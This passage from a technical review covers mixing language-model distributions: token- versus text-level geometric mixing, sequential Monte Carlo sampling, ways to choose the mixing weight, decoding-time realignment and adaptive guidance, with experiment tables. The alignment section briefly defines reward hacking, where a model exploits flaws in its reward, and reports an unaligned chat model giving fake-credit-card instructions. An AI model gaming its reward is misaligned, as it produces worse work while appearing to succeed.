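After "a", X and Y each score √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so Z = 0.6, and token-level mixing rescales both to 0.5. Text-level mixing doesn't rescale at this step, so the two texts that begin with "a" score 0.15 each and "Carl Sagan" scores 0.5. Dividing by their sum of 0.8 gives "Carl Sagan" a probability of 0.625. The text-level mixture is also closer to the two models. Its average divergence from them, which is the quantity geometric mixing minimises, is 0.223 nats, against 0.255 for the token-level mixture.

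The gap grows when the models disagree over more tokens. If they differed this much for ten tokens after "a", the product would be 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006. Text-level mixing would then start with "a" about 0.6 percent of the time, compared with half the time for token-level mixing.

Software could sample the text-level mixture one token at a time if it knew what lay ahead. The exact rule multiplies each token's geometric score by a look-ahead factor:

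G(x | prefix) ∝ p(x)^(1−λ) q(x)^λ · F(x), where F(x) = Σ p(rest)^(1−λ) q(rest)^λ

The sum runs over every possible continuation after x. In the example, F is 0.6 for "a" and 1 for "Carl", which changes their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.375 and 0.625. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) derives such a factor for any rule that multiplies the base model's probabilities by a positive number at each token, including the additive form and contrast pairs. Computing the factor exactly is infeasible for real text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences for the next twenty tokens.

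### A test with physicists and authors

Chan and colleagues measured the gap on GPT-2 by adapting the prompt intersection task from *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023). The aim was to find endings that suit both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Chan and colleagues used beam search, which extends the most promising partial texts in parallel, to produce 200 completions under the token-level product. They then scored each completion with the token-level product and with the product of its two whole-text probabilities.

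"Carl Sagan." scored relatively well at the text level, and "a great guy." at the token level. Words such as "a" and "my" are likely openings after both prompts, so the token-level product gives them high scores before the rest of the text exists. As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions under a prompt that states the goal directly, "My favorite physicist and author is". That prompt's probabilities had a correlation of 0.958 with the text-level scores and 0.090 with the token-level scores, the latter too small to distinguish from zero.

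The contrast is striking, but it comes from one pair of prompts, an old model and completions that a search had selected. Some of the 0.958 may also arise because a rare or long completion is unlikely under any prompt. The score under a single prompt would be a useful control.

### Additive mixing and guidance

Chan and colleagues describe the test as plain multiplication, p · q, which is the additive form at λ = 1. Here Z is below 1 whenever the next token is uncertain, even if the models agree. If q = p, Z is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 when one continuation is certain and 0.1 when ten are equally likely. So "a", which many different tokens can follow, would end up less likely than "Carl" at the text level even if the models agreed.

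Researchers have studied this one-model case separately because sharpening a model's distribution can improve its reasoning. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) distinguish a low temperature, which sharpens each next-token distribution, from the "power distribution", which raises the probability of whole texts to a power. They observe that the power distribution favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, while a low temperature favours tokens with many unlikely ones. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely endings, and another has a probability of 0.4 and a single ending. Squaring the two words' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one gives the first word 0.69. Doing the same with the probabilities of whole texts gives the second word 0.82.

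Guidance (λ > 1) reverses the effect of differences between the models, because Z is then at least 1 and grows as they diverge. A text-level mixture would therefore favour passages where the models differ. In the "Carl Sagan" example at λ = 2, Z after "a" is 8.1, and text-level guidance would begin with "a" 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for token-level guidance. Exact text-level guidance could therefore exaggerate a style even more than the usual token-level version.

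### One model per text or one per token

Text-level arithmetic mixing needs no rescaling, because the average of two distributions over texts already adds up to 1:

M(y) = (1−λ) p(y) + λ q(y)

Sampling from M means choosing one model, the style model with probability λ, which then generates the entire text. Token-level mixing with a fixed λ repeats that choice at every token, as the two-stage draw of Fu and colleagues shows explicitly. At λ = 0.5, the chance that the same model then generates every token of a twenty-token sentence is about two in a million.

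The text-level mixture can also run token by token, but λ must then change as the text grows. The probability of x after a given prefix is M(prefix, x) / M(prefix), which works out to

(1−λₜ) p(x | prefix) + λₜ q(x | prefix), where λₜ = λ q(prefix) / [(1−λ) p(prefix) + λ q(prefix)]

This is Bayes' rule, and λₜ is the probability, given the text so far, that the style model is generating it. Each new token multiplies the odds λₜ/(1−λₜ) by q(x)/p(x). If the weight starts at 0.5, the word "quoth", which is 16 times as likely under q as under p, raises it to 0.94, while "said" lowers it to 0.14. After a sentence or two, the weight is usually close to 0 or 1.

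Mixing token by token with a fixed weight can combine two voices within a phrase. In an invented example, the base model opens with "you" 90 percent of the time and "thou" 10 percent, and the style model does the reverse. Each model follows its more frequent pronoun with the correct verb ("you are" or "thou art") 99 percent of the time, but does so for the other pronoun only 60 percent of the time. Either model alone writes "you art" or "thou are" in 4.9 percent of cases, and so does the text-level mixture. The token-level mixture at λ = 0.5 does so in 20.5 percent of cases, because the pronoun and the verb often come from different models. A stronger base model would make fewer such errors, since it would more often follow "thou" with "art".

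*DEMix Layers* (2021) combines models trained on different subjects, using Bayesian weights that it recalculates at every token. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) averaged eight specialised models with such weights and obtained a perplexity of 14.6 over 16 kinds of text, compared with 16.3 for a single model trained with the same computation. They found that a few models usually received nearly all the weight. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023) also updates its weights at every token, but reports that freezing them for the second half of a document did no harm. All these results concern the prediction of existing text, most of which has a stable subject.

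Users rarely want the exact text-level average when mixing in a style. At λ = 0.2, it produces one text in five in the full style and leaves the other four unsteered. A user who wants a little of the style in every text needs a token-level or geometric mixture.

### Sampling whole texts with sequential Monte Carlo

Geometric mixing has no such shortcut, since the text-level version does not amount to choosing a model. Chan and colleagues approximate it with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that writes several drafts at once and shifts effort toward the drafts with the best scores so far. For a product of two models, it works like this:

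1. Extend. Every draft, or "particle", starts empty with a weight of 1. The software draws the next token of each draft from the token-level mixture.
2. Weight. The software multiplies each draft's weight by Z at that step, which restores the factor that token-level mixing drops.
3. Resample. If the weights have become too uneven, the software draws a new set of drafts from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and then makes the weights equal. Drafts with low weights tend to disappear, and drafts with high weights tend to multiply.

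The three steps repeat until every draft has ended. The software then outputs one draft, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. To decide when to resample, the software computes the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of drafts when all weights are equal and 1 when a single draft has all the weight. Chan and colleagues resampled when it fell below 90 percent of the number of drafts.

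In the "Carl Sagan" example, suppose five of ten drafts begin with "a" and five with "Carl". After the second word, each "a" draft has a weight of 0.6 and each "Carl" draft has a weight of 1. "Carl Sagan" then has 5 of the total weight of 8, or 0.625, which is exactly its text-level probability. The effective sample size is 9.4, so the drafts are not resampled. One more disagreement of the same size would lower it to 8.2. The drafts would then be resampled, and on average about seven of the ten new ones would begin with "Carl".

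The result approaches the true text-level mixture as the number of drafts grows. It can be inaccurate with few drafts, because a conflict affects the weights only after a draft has reached it, and by then every surviving draft may have started badly. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training functions to estimate the future value of a partial text. These functions replace the look-ahead factor F, but they require extra training, which mixing usually avoids. If the models use different tokenizers, Chan and colleagues run the same three steps on bytes.

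### Products and averages on five tasks

Chan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 (14B). The tasks were sorting words alphabetically, writing SQL database queries, producing data in a prescribed JSON format, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU). In the main experiments, p and q came from the same model under two prompts and were weighted equally. Each run used ten drafts and 100 cases per task, and the scores are averages over five runs. Accuracy is the share of the final weight that falls on drafts with a correct answer.

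The rules came from the family of generalised means, including the minimum, which scores a text by the lower of its two probabilities.

| Task | Model | Better single prompt | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | Llama | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 |
| Word sorting | Qwen | 13.6 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 9.6 |
| Word sorting | Phi | 26.2 | 29.0 | 28.5 | 27.3 |
| SQL | Llama | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 |
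| SQL | Qwen | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 52.4 |
| SQL | Phi | 36.4 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 33.6 |
| JSON | Llama | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 |
| JSON | Qwen | 95.9 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| JSON | Phi | 87.8 | 88.3 | 87.1 | 86.1 |
| Mathematics | Llama | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 |
| Mathematics | Qwen | 84.8 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics | Phi | 15.4 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 3.9 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
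| Multiple choice | Qwen | 73.3 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 71.9 |
| Multiple choice | Phi | 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 74.2 |

The product beat the average in 14 of the 15 comparisons and tied in the other. It beat the better single prompt in eight cases and did worse in seven, including all three multiple-choice tests. Combining two prompts helped most when both had some success on the same questions.

The average draws each text from a single model, so its accuracy must equal the average of the two prompts' accuracies and can never exceed that of the better prompt. On mathematics, Phi scored 15.4 and 5.3 percent under the two prompts, so an exact average would score 10.4 percent. The measured figure was 3.9 percent, evidently because ten drafts were too few for an accurate sample.

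These scores compare different rules, but testing whether text-level sampling helps requires using the same rule at both levels. On word sorting with Phi, the product scored 26.2 percent when mixed token by token and 28.5 percent with sequential Monte Carlo. The minimum rose from 26.6 to 29.0 percent. The margins of error overlap, but all four rules tested scored between 26.0 and 26.6 percent at the token level, and the product's advantage on this task appeared only when sampling took account of whole texts. Across tasks, closer approximations to the text-level target mostly came with higher accuracy for the product and the minimum, but not for the average or the maximum.

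Resampling contributed little. When Chan and colleagues turned it off under the minimum rule for word sorting, SQL and JSON, no score changed by more than about half a point. For outputs this short, it was enough to generate ten complete drafts by token-level mixing and choose among them by weight.

### The cost, and the case for staying at the token level

Sequential Monte Carlo with ten drafts took somewhat more than twice as long as token-level mixing on the JSON task:

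| Method | Llama, seconds per case | Qwen, seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no mixing | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Token-level mixing | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| Ten drafts | 4.62 | 4.86 |
| 25 drafts | 8.62 | 9.14 |
| 75 drafts | 19.54 | 26.24 |

Mixing token by token took six to eight times as long as running the unmixed model. Dekoninck and colleagues measured a ratio of only about two for a single style prompt, so part of the extra time must come from the software. Running on bytes with ten drafts took between 76 and 155 seconds.

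Sampling from the text-level target is harder for long texts. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis that when complete drafts are weighted without resampling, the number needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that produced the drafts. If that divergence grew by 0.1 nats per token, it would be 10 nats after 100 tokens, which would require roughly 22,000 drafts. Resampling reduces the number needed, but most surviving drafts soon descend from the same few openings.

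Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found this in the one-model case, with whole-text probabilities raised to the fourth power. The effective number of drafts fell from 64 to about eight within 64 tokens, and the final set had only six distinct openings. On competition mathematics, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 39.0 percent with ordinary sampling, 63.1 percent at a low temperature and 70.6 percent with sequential Monte Carlo. Low temperature, the token-level method, therefore gave about three quarters of the gain. A cruder method reached 70.0 percent by writing 16 drafts and, every 64 tokens, keeping copies of the four most probable.

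Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the text-level distribution closely. The instruction-tuned Qwen model reached 78.4 percent accuracy, up from 75.4 percent at a low temperature, but Phi-3.5 mini did worse than with sequential Monte Carlo. The base Qwen model collapsed into very short answers, because a short text has fewer probabilities to multiply together. The approximate samplers had avoided this problem only because they did not reach the text-level distribution. These results support the view that token-level methods are good enough. Decoding-time realignment, which blends a model with its fine-tuned version, relies on the same per-token approximation.

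None of these experiments tested style, and Chan and colleagues list open-ended writing among the tasks they did not evaluate. Their two prompts had the same correct answer, so agreement between the resulting predictions suggested that the answer was right. A base model and a style model are meant to favor different wording, and similar predictions may only mean that a passage is stylistically neutral.

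The weights make this a practical problem, because Z depends on the text so far and not on the token drawn next. After '"Stay," he', a draft's weight falls to 61 percent of its previous value whether the next word is "quoth" or "said". Ten such dialogue tags would leave less than 1 percent of it. Text-level geometric mixing would therefore give more weight to drafts with little dialogue, because old romances and modern prose differ in their dialogue. It would also avoid dead ends, such as points where neither model's most likely token keeps a high probability and the mixture shifts towards unsuitable tokens. Z does not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement, so text-level mixing may improve coherence while weakening the style.

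A developer who wants some of the benefit could generate a few drafts with token-level geometric mixing and compare their Z values, which the software computes anyway. The comparison would have to allow for length. If Z averaged 0.9, fifty extra tokens would cut a draft's weight nearly two-hundredfold, so the shortest draft would usually have the highest weight. Dividing the sum of log Z by the number of tokens removes that bias, though the result is no longer an exact text-level mixture. Talwar and colleagues tried the same adjustment when choosing among complete drafts by probability. The base Qwen model scored 67.2 percent on competition mathematics when they chose by the average per token, compared with 62.6 percent when they chose by the total.

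## How is the mixing weight chosen?

In geometric mixing, λ works as an exchange rate between style and distance from the base model. A convenient measure of style is the log ratio log(q(x)/p(x)), which is positive for tokens that the style distribution makes more likely than the base model does and negative for the others. Of all possible next-token distributions r, the geometric mixture has the highest value of

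E[log(q/p)] − (1/λ) · KL(r‖p)

where E is the average under r. The second term is a charge for leaving the base model. At λ = 0.1, another nat of divergence is worthwhile only if it adds at least ten nats of log ratio. At λ = 1, it needs to add only one.

### More weight means more style at a single step

Brekelmans, Nielsen and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, treat geometric mixtures as an exponential family, a class of distributions with simple derivatives. Write φ(x) for log(q(x)/p(x)), so that g(x) = p(x) exp(λφ(x)) / Z. As λ grows, each token's probability changes at the rate

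dg(x)/dλ = g(x) · [φ(x) − E(φ)]

where E(φ) is now the average under g. Tokens with an above-average φ gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by φ(x) and summing over the vocabulary gives

dE(φ)/dλ = E(φ²) − E(φ)² = Var(φ)

A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only when p and q are identical. Every increase in λ therefore raises the expected log ratio, even above λ = 1. The divergence also rises, at the rate

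dKL(g‖p)/dλ = λ · Var(φ)

Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1/λ, the exchange rate again. The four-token example, the word after '"Stay," he', shows the diminishing returns:

| λ | Expected log ratio | KL(g‖p), nats | "replied" | "quoth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.63 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | −1.42 | 0.01 | 0.265 | 0.077 |
| 0.25 | −1.04 | 0.08 | 0.278 | 0.140 |
| 0.5 | −0.12 | 0.43 | 0.257 | 0.327 |
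| 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 0.182 | 0.584 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 0.099 | 0.800 |
| 1.5 | 2.65 | 2.77 | 0.019 | 0.969 |

An individual word's probability can rise and then fall as λ increases. "Replied" has a log ratio of −0.93, so its probability rises until the average log ratio reaches that value, near λ = 0.29, and falls after that.

If style falls by this measure as λ rises, the cause must lie outside the exact single step. The context may have drifted, since a strong push towards the style at one token can lead into a passage for which the style corpus offers no guidance. The cause may also be approximation. The result also holds for whole texts in a text-level mixture, but token-level mixing drops the normalisers, so the result is no longer guaranteed. Finally, the software may have a fault, such as a rule that penalises only the tokens listed in a table.

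Style perplexity, a different measure of style, depends only on log q and can rise with more weight on q. If q is a flatter version of p, the added weight flattens the output and raises its style perplexity. This cannot happen at a single step of the additive form, because expected log q increases with the weight at the rate Var(log q), which is never negative. The steep rise in style perplexity in Ahmed's sweep therefore cannot come from correct additive steps alone.

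### Setting λ by a divergence budget

Because the divergence rises steadily with λ, a developer can set a limit on it and solve for λ by bisection. Suppose the limit is 0.1 nats for the word after '"Stay," he'. The software first tries λ = 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0.43 nats and exceeds the limit. It then tries 0.25, which gives 0.08, and 0.375, which gives 0.21, and keeps halving the interval until it settles on a λ of about 0.28. At that weight, "quoth" has a probability of 0.16. Each trial reuses the logits that the two models have already computed, so ten trials add little to the running time.

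The KL budgets for each token add up to a budget for the whole text. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) states that the KL divergence between steered and unsteered texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over prefixes that the steered model generates. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token text has a budget of 20 nats. Using prefixes from the unsteered model would give the wrong total, since steering changes which prefixes arise.

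If the effect on later context is ignored, a constant λ gives a higher expected log ratio than any other way of dividing the same total divergence among tokens, including an equal split. This is because the gain per unit of added divergence is the same at every step. A constant λ allows more divergence where the models disagree more. For small λ, the divergence at a step is about ½ Var(φ) λ², so halving λ cuts it to a quarter. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses the same quadratic approximation to divide a budget among the steps of diffusion language models, which refine a text over several passes.

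A limit per token still helps protect against a single very damaging step, as long as it is only a maximum. Where p and q nearly agree, the loss may be less than 0.1 nats even at λ = 1. Software that always raised λ until the loss reached the limit would push λ above 1 there and exaggerate trivial differences.

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) avoids the search with a formula based on the fact that KL(p‖g) is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared changes in the logits. For a limit of 0.1 nats in the example, the formula gives λ = 0.12, at which the true divergence is only about 0.015 nats. The formula keeps the divergence within the limit but makes λ much smaller than necessary, and bisection takes almost no compute.

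A developer can instead set a target for style and find the smallest λ that reaches it. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) does this for image generation, where the target is an average reward and the reward measures how well an image fits the request. The smallest sufficient strength gives the distribution closest to the base model of all those that meet the target. For a mixture, one natural target is an expected log ratio of zero, where g is equally far from p and q. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the Chernoff point. In the example, it lies at λ = 0.53, with a divergence of 0.49 nats from each model.

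A divergence budget fails when it is used up by changes to content rather than style. KL divergence measures only how far probabilities move, so replacing "London" with "Paris" may add no more divergence than replacing "said" with "quoth".

### Decoding-time realignment

The clearest theory of λ comes from research on alignment, the training that turns a language model into a helpful and harmless assistant. A reward r(y) scores each text y, often by predicting human preferences. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original (reference) model. If β is too large, the model hardly changes. If it is too small, the model exploits flaws in the reward and writes worse text, which is called reward hacking. Finding a good β usually takes several training runs.

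Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that one run is enough in principle. Let p be the reference model. The best possible model under penalty β is

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / C

where C makes the probabilities of all texts sum to one. Rearranging gives exp(r(y)/β) = C q(y)/p(y). Now change the penalty to β/λ. Before rescaling, the best model gives text y a score of

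p(y) exp(λ r(y)/β) = p(y) · [C q(y)/p(y)]^λ = C^λ · p(y)^(1−λ) q(y)^λ

The factor C^λ is the same for every text, so it cancels in the rescaling and leaves the text-level geometric mixture of p and q. Models trained with different penalties are therefore all mixtures of the same reference model and the same aligned model. A λ of 2 corresponds to half the original penalty, a λ of 0.5 to twice the original penalty, and a λ of 0 to an infinite penalty.

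The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it applies to whole texts. The method, DeRa, approximates the result with ordinary token-level geometric mixing. For style, λ has an exact meaning only if developers trained q from p by rewarding the style under a KL penalty. A separate model trained on a novel has no β, so λ is only an exchange rate.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by retraining models at several penalties and comparing them with DeRa. In a simple case, the reward depended only on whether a summary's length was between 40 and 50. DeRa and the retrained models received similar rewards and produced summaries of similar length as λ varied. Summary quality fell as the reward rose, because text can be the right length without summarising anything.

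A more realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts. Liu and colleagues aligned a T5-Large model with β = 0.1 and tried λ = 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. The language model PaLM 2 chose the better of two summaries for 1,000 test posts. Some values of λ above 1 beat the aligned model, and retraining confirmed that the original penalty had been too strong. DeRa and the retrained models agreed well on PaLM 2's judgements, even above λ = 1. A second measure was how often a model gave a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. On this measure, the gap between DeRa and the retrained models widened as λ grew. DeRa is therefore better at finding promising penalties than at reproducing the retrained models exactly.

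In the hallucination experiment, PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments for and against a proposal into prose without adding new ones. The alignment data contained only 91 examples, 60 of them for training. Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0.011 to 10 and gave sample outputs for a text about student debt. At λ = 0.011, the model added a claim about low-income borrowers that was not on the list. At λ = 2, it connected the two given arguments in ordinary prose and added nothing. At λ = 5, it copied them word for word and inserted the stray strings "301" and "text20". In this example, raising the weight first improved faithfulness and then damaged the language, but one example cannot establish how often λ = 2 prevents hallucination.

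The chat model Zephyr-7b showed a similar pattern when a user asked how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 it gave instructions, and at λ = 1 it warned against the idea. At λ = 10 it still refused, but words ran together and the sentence was ungrammatical.

Liu and colleagues also tested Zephyr with λ from 0 to 2 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The score was near its peak at λ = 1, the value they would have chosen on chat quality alone, and only slightly lower at 0.5. They suspected that the lower weight would preserve more of the reference model's mathematical ability, so they retrained Zephyr at the corresponding penalty. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original aligned model, while accuracy on school mathematics rose from 12.7 to 30.0 percent. The reference model's accuracy was 36.5 percent.

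DeRa runs two full models, which doubles generation time and memory use. Averaging the two models' weights into one network avoids this but gives worse results. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using DeRa to find a good λ and then training a single model with the corresponding penalty.

Later work mostly tries to remove the second model. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained one model to imitate the mixture at a chosen λ. They mixed a small reasoning model with a version of it trained further on mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a competition mathematics test, the original scored 30.0 percent and the further-trained version 37.5 percent. A model trained to imitate the mixture scored 41.3 percent at λ = 1.5 but 29.6 percent at λ = 10.

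They also ran DeRa itself at λ = 2. It beat standard preference training on all the reported chat measures for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but did worse on nearly all of them for models with 1.5 and 3 billion. A weight above 1 that suits one model may therefore work poorly on a smaller one.

*First-Order Steering* (2026) uses the geometric mixture as a training target for a single model with adjustable strengths. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends DeRa to image generation, where each step draws from a continuous distribution instead of a vocabulary.

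### Tuning on held-out text

The oldest practical rule is to choose the λ that gives the lowest perplexity on text that neither model has seen. For geometric mixing with fixed models, the best λ makes the expected log ratio under the mixture, averaged over the positions in the text, equal to the average log ratio of the tokens that actually occur. Since the expected value always rises with λ, bisection finds the best λ.

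Suppose '"Stay," he' occurs four times in the held-out text, followed twice by "said", once by "replied" and once by "quoth". The average log ratio of these words is −0.43, and the mixture matches this average at λ = 0.43. A text where "quoth" followed more often would give a higher λ.

*Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) estimates the weight directly instead of searching for it. At each token of a labelled text, it computes roughly the step size in the steering direction that would best improve the prediction of the correct token. It combines these values into one constant for all later generation.

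Both methods take little compute because the software only scores existing text, but the λ they select depends on which text is used. Held-out chapters from the same novel share its characters and subjects as well as its style, so they lead to a λ that is too high for a user who wants the style in a business letter. Ordinary modern prose gives a λ near zero. The ideal text would have the target style and the user's subject matter, but a developer with plenty of it would have less need for mixing.

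Another problem is that a weight that lowers perplexity on held-out text may not improve generated text. A human wrote every prefix in held-out text, so an error at one token cannot spoil the next, as it can during generation. This happened in the experiment with stored passages, where a weight that clearly lowered perplexity did not make readers prefer the generated text. Messner and Lippincott instead aimed for output whose perplexity matched that of real dialogue. This measure does test generated text, but it cannot distinguish dialect from nonsense.

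### Sweeping λ and reading off the frontier

In a sweep, the developer generates text at several values of λ and scores each set for style, content and coherence. The developer discards any value if another scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining values form the Pareto frontier, and the developer chooses among them based on which measures matter most.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, provide a detailed sweep. Their model contains one extra layer trained on human preferences. Each input passes through the network both with and without the trained layer's changes, and the software mixes the two sets of logits. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

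| λ | Difficult requests, win rate % | Chat score, first turn | Chat score, second turn | School mathematics % | Truthfulness % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.2 | 56.4 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.8 | 57.3 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.7 | 58.4 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 8.48 | 5.94 | 69.0 | 59.6 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.5 | 61.1 |

The best λ is 0 for mathematics, 0.5 for the second turn of a conversation, 1.5 for difficult requests, and 2 for the other two measures. All five settings are on the frontier. Someone who tested λ only on first replies would choose λ = 2 and miss the damage to follow-up answers.

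The pattern also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the mathematics score rose from 57.0 percent at λ = 0 to 60.7 percent at λ = 1, then fell to 54.7 percent at λ = 2. A λ chosen for one pair of models is therefore only a starting point for another.

Sweeps are the most direct of the practical rules, since they test the kind of text that users will see. They fail when the metric gives good scores to bad text, as perplexity does with repetition. If a developer tries many settings on a few prompts, as in Ahmed's sweep, one setting may also look good by chance, so the developer needs to confirm the chosen λ on new prompts. Even a reliable sweep gives the setting that is best on average, which may be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another.

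### Changing λ at every token

AdaCAD adjusts the weight according to how much the two distributions disagree. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *ADACAD*, designed it for questions that come with a document. The model may remember an outdated answer while the document contains the correct one. Let p be the distribution without the document and q the distribution with it. An earlier method, context-aware decoding, samples from

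g(x) ∝ q(x) · [q(x)/p(x)]^α

which is guidance at λ = 1 + α, with the same α for every token. AdaCAD sets α at each step t to the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits:

αₜ = JSD(pₜ, qₜ)

The weight λ therefore ranges from 1, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when they have no tokens in common. For the word after '"Stay," he', the divergence is 0.50 bits, so λ would be 1.5. Bayesian updating instead adjusts λ according to which model better predicted the text so far.

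Wang and colleagues tested the rule on Llama 3 70B with two sets of questions. In one, they used documents altered to contradict the usual answer. In the other, they edited the documents to agree with the answer the model already gave. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Document contradicts the model | Document agrees | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt, no guidance | 51.6 | 88.2 | 69.9 |
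| Fixed α = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 | 74.6 |

AdaCAD avoids most of the harm that a fixed weight does when the document agrees with the model, but it gives up more than half of the fixed weight's benefit when the document contradicts the model. The highest α during an answer averaged 0.45 with contradictory documents and 0.28 with agreeing ones, well below the fixed value of 1. AdaCAD leads overall on an equal mix of the two cases, but on these figures the fixed weight would do better if more than about 57 percent of the documents contradicted the model.

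Across four models and six question sets, AdaCAD scored on average 14.2 points higher than the fixed weight and 2.4 points higher than no guidance. Much of the gain over no guidance came from the set with contradictory documents. On the other five sets, AdaCAD with Llama 3 8B did about as well as no guidance (an average of 62.6 versus 62.9 percent) and better than a fixed α tuned separately for each set on 500 examples (59.2 percent).

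For long texts, Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3, because the divergence was low at the start of a summary, where both distributions give generic openings high probability. When Llama 3 70B summarised meetings, its factual consistency score rose from 76.7 without guidance to 83.9 with a fixed α of 0.5 and 85.1 with AdaCAD, so most of the gain came from guidance itself rather than from adapting α.

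AdaCAD gives more weight to the second distribution when the two disagree more, which may be the wrong rule for style mixing. When a document conflicts with a model's memory, the model should usually follow the document. But a base model and a small style model may disagree strongly either at a typical stylistic word or at a name or fact that the style model hasn't learned, and AdaCAD would give the style model a large weight in both cases. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) applies the opposite rule, keeping a specialised model's tokens while the divergence from a general reasoning model is low and switching to the general model when it is high. That protects facts, but a style model in the specialised role would be switched off at the words that distinguish the style. Divergence alone cannot separate stylistic words from unfamiliar facts. AdaCAD is a better fit when q is the base model under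 a style prompt, because both distributions then have the same knowledge.

### Searching for a strength for each text

One alternative is to keep the strength constant within a text but choose it separately for each one. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, published in September 2026, does this for activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state instead of mixing output distributions. The software looks for the strength α with the highest value of

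α · (length of the output) / (1 + collapse penalty)

The penalty grows with the cross-entropy and the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered distributions, and shrinks as the steered distribution spreads out. The software rejects any text that ends by repeating the passage just before it, or that reaches the length limit with little sign of ending.

A preliminary search finds a workable strength, α, for the task. For each new text, the software starts at that value and raises α step by step until the output breaks down, then lowers it again. If the output breaks down at the starting value, the software lowers α until it no longer does. A short final search refines α within the valid range.

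On Reddit posts, the style score with a fixed strength peaked near α = 0.5, and the meaning-preservation score fell sharply above that. The search reached the same peak style score, 0.48, with a meaning-preservation score of 0.69. It was about 25 percent faster than a plain binary search for each text.

The same procedure could choose λ, but its formula doesn't measure the target style or the source's meaning. It assumes that greater strength means more style, and it accepts any output that avoids loops and stays near the unsteered distribution, so a fluent sentence with a wrong date would pass. The length factor also favours longer outputs at equal strength. Each trial requires generating text, so the method suits short rewrites better than long documents or live conversation.

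### A theory of steering strength

Sweeps over fixed strengths and per-text searches both suggest that a middle range of strengths works best. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) offers an explanation of why this happens in activation steering. The steering vector is the average of a model's internal states over texts that show a concept, such as joy, minus the average over texts that don't. The strength α multiplies this vector.

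Their proofs use a simplified model in which each context belongs to a single concept and training has reproduced the data perfectly. In that model, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(x)) before rescaling, where M(x) measures how much more likely the token is after texts with the concept than after texts without it. A contrast pair whose two style distributions ignore the current prefix gives the same formula.

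The theory predicts that as α increases, most tokens rise in probability, peak and decline, as "replied" does in the four-token example. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. So over some range of α, the related tokens are still gaining probability and the distribution has not yet collapsed onto a few of them. The total probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve. Near α = 0, the cross-entropy on ordinary text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, rises with the square of α.

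Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including "evil", "joy" and "coding". The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted, and cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero. The S-shaped curve also mostly appeared, but in some cases punctuation became the most likely output and the text degenerated before the concept could become dominant.

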